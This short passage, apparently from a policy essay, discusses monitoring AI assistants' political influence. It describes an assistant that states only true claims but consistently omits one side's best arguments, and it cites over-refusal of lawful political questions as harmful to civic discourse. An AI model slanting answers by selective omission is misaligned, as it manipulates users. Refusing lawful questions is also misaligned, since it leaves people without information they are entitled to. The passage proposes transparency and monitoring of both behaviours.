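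Some influence will fall between these cases, such as an assistant that makes only true claims but consistently leaves out one side's best arguments. Blocking those claims would be hard to justify, but publishing the pattern would let users judge it and expose a developer that blocked too much. An EU report quoted by Tech Policy Press warns that excessive moderation can itself damage civic discourse. A monitoring system should count an assistant's refusals to answer lawful political questions as carefully as its false answers.
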